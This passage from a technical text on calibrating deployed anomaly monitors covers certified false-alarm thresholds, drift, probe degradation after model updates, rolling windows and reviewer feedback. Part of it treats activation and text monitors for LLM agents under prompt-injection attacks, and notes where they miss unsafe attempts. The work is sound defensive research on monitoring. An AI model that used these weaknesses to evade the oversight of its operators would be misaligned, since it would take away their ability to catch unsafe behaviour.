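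Gao used the order-statistic bound used earlier for certified thresholds to set each threshold so that, with 95% confidence, its false-alarm rate would be at most 10%. The table shows the results for the main activation monitor in each setting.

| Setting | Ordinary cases for calibration | Certified upper bound | False-alarm rate on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 8.8% | 2.0% |
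| Refusals | 372 | 9.9% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 8.9% | 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | None | No threshold |

In AgentDojo, the false-alarm rate was about twice the certified bound, though this estimate comes from only 75 ordinary cases, 14 of which were false alarms (95% interval 10.6% to 29.3%). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The test cases involved different user tasks from the calibration cases. AgentDojo also combines each user task with several malicious instructions, so the 100 calibration cases may be less independent than the bound requires.

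False-alarm rates also differed between groups of tools. With a target rate of 5%, a comparison monitor that used both visible text and forecasts from another model had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall, but 14.3% in tasks that used the messaging service Slack. Both rates come from the same two false alarms, which occurred among 14 ordinary Slack cases. The exact 95% interval for the Slack rate runs from about 2% to 43%, so more Slack cases are needed to tell whether the threshold fails there.

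Gao's procedure abstains on ST-WebAgentBench because it cannot certify any finite threshold from 23 ordinary cases. Certifying even a 10% false-alarm rate requires at least 29. An infinite threshold would never raise an alarm, and a dashboard might show the absence of false alarms as a perfect result. The dashboard should show a monitor without a usable threshold as inactive.

The audit's results also differed with the alarm unit. Each AgentDojo case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a single alarm on a safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. When Gao recalibrated for the first attempt only, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% target, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts. A monitor with an AUROC of 92% for single attempts caught none of the 38. These numbers are small and come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one type of attack,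 so they are weak evidence of how often such monitors fail. They do show that operators still need to measure false alarms after launch, even if a monitor has a high AUROC or a certificate.

### Drift within a source and changes in traffic

After launch, the scores within a source may drift, or the sources' shares of traffic may change. Per-source thresholds don't protect the overall false-alarm rate against drift. They do protect it against changes in traffic shares, as shown earlier, but if source B in the three-source example grows from 10% to 30% of the traffic, its reviewers still get three times as many alarms.

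Suppose instead that B's ordinary scores rise by 0.1, half a standard deviation. B's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6%, but the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.8%, which an operator could easily overlook. A fall of 0.1 is even harder to notice because it lowers B's false-alarm rate by only 3.4 points, to 1.6%. The chance of detecting an anomaly three standard deviations above B's new mean would then be 80% instead of 91%.

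Checking every source for drift every day produces some false warnings. With 100 ordinary inputs a day and a true false-alarm rate of 5%, a source has ten or more false alarms by chance on 2.8% of days. With 20 such sources, a rule that reports drift at ten false alarms would give a false warning roughly every other day. Requiring an excess over several days, or a higher daily count, avoids most of these warnings but delays the discovery of real drift.

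*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) measured how drift affects detectors for groups of accounts that copy a model by querying it. With thresholds set on early weeks for a 1% false-alarm rate, the detectors fired on 12% of later weeks that contained no attack. Later weeks contained more extreme individual users than any calibration week, and the traffic as a whole had drifted.

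Building artificial calibration weeks from randomly drawn accounts didn't help, because it destroyed the clusters and trends that the tests respond to. Using whole past weeks, each compared with traffic from an earlier period, worked better, but only one test stayed within its target, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. The others ranged from 2.9% to 14.2%. Whole weeks are also scarce, and a conformal threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate per week needs 99 ordinary ones, almost two years of data.

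### Model updates

A detector that reads a model's activations depends on that model staying the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how updates affect linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The probes were trained on two open models to detect harmful requests, high stakes, personal information, or prompts that a model should refuse. Duan kept each probe fixed, updated the model and measured the AUROC again.

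The updates included quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC (points) | AUROC fell by at least 5 points | AUROC below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three kinds) | 840 | −0.2 to −0.6 | 1.9% | 0 |
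| LoRA | 720 | −3.7 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −3.8 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 240 | −5.7 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large performance drops in 57% of combinations, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. Newly trained probes recovered nearly all of the loss, so the information was still in the activations but in a different direction.

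That makes a simple repair possible. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and used the old probe to score the mapped activations. Of the 216 combinations tested, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient, requiring a combination only to regain half of the lost AUROC or exceed 70%, but the fragile probes for personal information returned to their original level. The repair requires access to the old model, so an operator should keep a copy until the new monitor works.

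Duan's results do not show how a fixed threshold performs after an update, because AUROC uses no threshold and the study's other main measure, the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, uses a newly chosen one. If an update raised every score by half a standard deviation, the AUROC would stay the same but a 5% false-alarm rate would become 12.6%. Even quantisation, which hardly changed the AUROC, could therefore change the false-alarm rates at existing thresholds, and by different amounts in different sources. After any update, the operator should run the stored calibration inputs through the new model and reset every source's threshold. The inputs themselves must be stored, because the old model's scores cannot be used to set the new thresholds.

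### Fixed schedules and rolling windows

The simplest way to follow drift is to recalibrate on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, using newly checked ordinary inputs. The threshold can become outdated between these dates. A rolling window recalculates the threshold every day from recent inputs, such as those from the last 30 days. It adapts quickly and needs no reviewers, but it also adapts to faults.

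Suppose a pump's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and bearing wear raises the mean by 0.002 a day. After 300 days the mean is 1.6, the same as for the worn pump in an earlier example. The table shows how many of the pump's recordings would raise an alarm on that day under different rules, each with a 5% target.

| Rule | Threshold on day 300 | Recordings flagged |
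|---|---|---|
| Fixed since launch | 1.33 | 91% |
| Rolling, last 30 days | 1.90 | 7% |
| Rolling, 30 days that end three months earlier | 1.72 | 28% |
| Rolling, last 30 days, but never above 1.5 | 1.50 | 69% |

As the fault developed, the ordinary rolling window's threshold rose with the pump's mean, staying about 0.3 above it, so the alarm rate barely rose above 5%. A sudden fault that raised the mean by 0.6 overnight would have set off alarms at once. Ending the window three months earlier slows this adjustment but doesn't prevent it.

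An absolute limit of 1.5 on the threshold prevents this, because the threshold can't follow the scores any higher. The operator can base the limit on the highest threshold that any inspected, healthy pump of the same type has needed. The rolling threshold would reach 1.5 after about 100 days, and reaching the limit is itself a reason to inspect the pump.

Another safeguard is a frozen reference set of recordings from a period when an inspection found the pump healthy. The operator compares the recent mean score with the mean for this set and inspects the pump when they differ by more than a fixed limit. If the limit is 0.15, three times the spread among healthy pumps in the earlier example, the 30-day mean would differ by more than that from around day 90. The set also helps identify the cause of a change. If the frozen recordings get higher scores than before, the detector has changed. If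 only new recordings get higher scores, the pump or its surroundings have changed.

Neither guard can distinguish wear from a harmless change such as an ageing microphone, so someone has to inspect the pump before the operator accepts a new normal level. The reference set also can't reveal a pump that was worn from the start.

An operator may leave flagged inputs out of a rolling window to keep anomalies out, but this can also make the flag rate climb. If all inputs are ordinary, the exclusion removes the highest-scoring 5%, and the next threshold flags 5% of the remainder as well, or 9.75% of all inputs. After another full window the rate is 14.3%, and it continues to rise. The window should therefore include flagged inputs that a reviewer has found to be ordinary.

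### A frozen reference for deepfake speech

*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk et al., 2026) shows how many alarms a frozen reference can cause. The paper's monitor runs alongside a detector that labels recordings as real or fake speech. For each new recording, it computes the Mahalanobis distance from the detector's features to those of the real and the fake training recordings. A recording is close to a group if its distance is within the limit that covers 95% of that group's training recordings. If it is close to only one group, it counts as familiar and the system accepts the detector's answer. If it is close to both or neither, it goes to review.

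Prokeš and colleagues tested four detectors, built from two designs and two training collections. The detectors flagged for review between 18% and 81% of new recordings from their own training collections, and between 58% and 91% of recordings from a collection made in real-world settings. The researchers point out that the new recordings came from different speakers and speech generators, and that real speech also drifts, for example because of different audio compression. Setting the limits on training recordings instead of a separate calibration set probably adds to the problem. The review rate also depended on how they estimated the spread of the features. A more stable estimate raised the rate from 9% to 21% for one detector on its own collection, and cut it from 28% to 18% for another.

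The monitor prevented nearly all the dangerous errors. One detector had accepted 62% of the fake recordings from real-world settings as real, and the monitor reduced the share accepted without review to 0.02%. But it sent 80% of all recordings in that test to review. That might suit a forensic laboratory with a few recordings a day, whereas a phone company would need new reference data before using such a monitor. All the tests used stored recordings, so the effect on reviewers in daily use is unknown.

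### Updating thresholds from reviewers' labels

Reviewers' decisions provide information that scores alone can't. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses these decisions to control missed anomalies. The paper calls these misses "false positives", so its 5% guarantee does not limit false alarms.

At first, a person checks every input. Once the method has found a usable threshold, a person checks every input that raises an alarm and a random share $p$ of those that pass. Their experiments use $p = 0.2$. Reviewers see only one in five of the passing inputs, so each OOD input they find there counts as five. With these weights, the method estimates the share of OOD inputs that each possible threshold would miss. It then chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

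$$\text{estimated share missed} + \text{safety margin} \le 5\% .$$

The margin shrinks as reviewers find more OOD inputs. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the share of OOD inputs missed stays at or below 5% at all times after an initial period, even though the threshold keeps changing. They assume that the distribution of OOD inputs doesn't change and that reviewers make no mistakes.

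The amount of human review needed depends on how common anomalies are. In simulations with 20% OOD inputs, an average of 1,770 inputs arrived before any could pass without review, and with 2.5% the average was 14,167. Both correspond to about 354 OOD inputs. In the workload example, where 0.1% of inputs are OOD, people would have to review about 354,000 inputs before the threshold became usable, and then 20% of the passing inputs, or nearly 200,000 a day. With separate thresholds, each source would need about 354 anomalies of its own. The simulations also used a smaller margin than the proof requires, so a full guarantee would take longer. The method suits settings where anomalies are common and missing one has serious consequences, such as a clinic that often receives the wrong type of scan.

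When the kind of anomaly changes, old examples bias the estimate, so Vishwakarma and colleagues also tried using only the latest 5,000 or 10,000 OOD inputs. The smaller window let them detect a change sooner but left a wider margin, so more ordinary inputs went to review. After detecting a change, a cautious operator can empty the window and go back to having people check every input. Until the change is detected, the share of OOD inputs missed can still exceed 5%.

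Yamada and colleagues extended the method in 2025 to retrain the score as well, using the OOD inputs that reviewers find. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and energy as the initial score, this let over 40% more ordinary inputs pass than updating the threshold alone, at the same limit on misses. When harder anomalies replaced the old ones, the retrained score at first missed more anomalies than the fixed one because it had specialised in the old kind, but it recovered quickly. They tested new kinds of objects and left changes such as noise or resolution to future work, although sources typically differ in these ways.

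Neither method controls false alarms. If ordinary scores drift upwards in one source, the share of missed anomalies may stay the same, so the threshold stays where it is while false alarms multiply. The random checks can reveal this with much less effort. Suppose a source sends 1,100 inputs in a week, 100 of which raise alarms, and reviewers find that 60 of these are ordinary. They also check 50 of the 1,000 passing inputs and find one anomaly, which suggests there are about 20 in the full 1,000. About 980 of the passing inputs are then ordinary, and the false-alarm rate is 60/1,040, or 5.8%. The detector caught 40 of an estimated 60 anomalies, but this estimate is very rough because it depends on the single anomaly found among the passing inputs.

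### What to log and when to recalibrate

For every input, the operator should log:

- the source, time and score, and the task or machine-day to which the input belongs
- the threshold in force and the versions of the model, detector and preprocessing
- the reviewer's decision, if any, and whether an alarm or a random check led to the review
- for a random check, the probability of selecting that input

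The operator should also store the calibration inputs and the frozen reference set for each source, as far as privacy rules allow.

Recalibration is due:

- after any change to the model, detector, preprocessing or sensor, before the new version's alarms count
- when the confidence interval for a source's false-alarm rate no longer includes the target
- when tasks or texts become much longer or shorter than those in the calibration set
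- when a source's recent scores differ from its frozen reference by more than the agreed amount, but only after an inspection
- on a fixed date even if none of these has happened, since a source with few reviews can drift unnoticed
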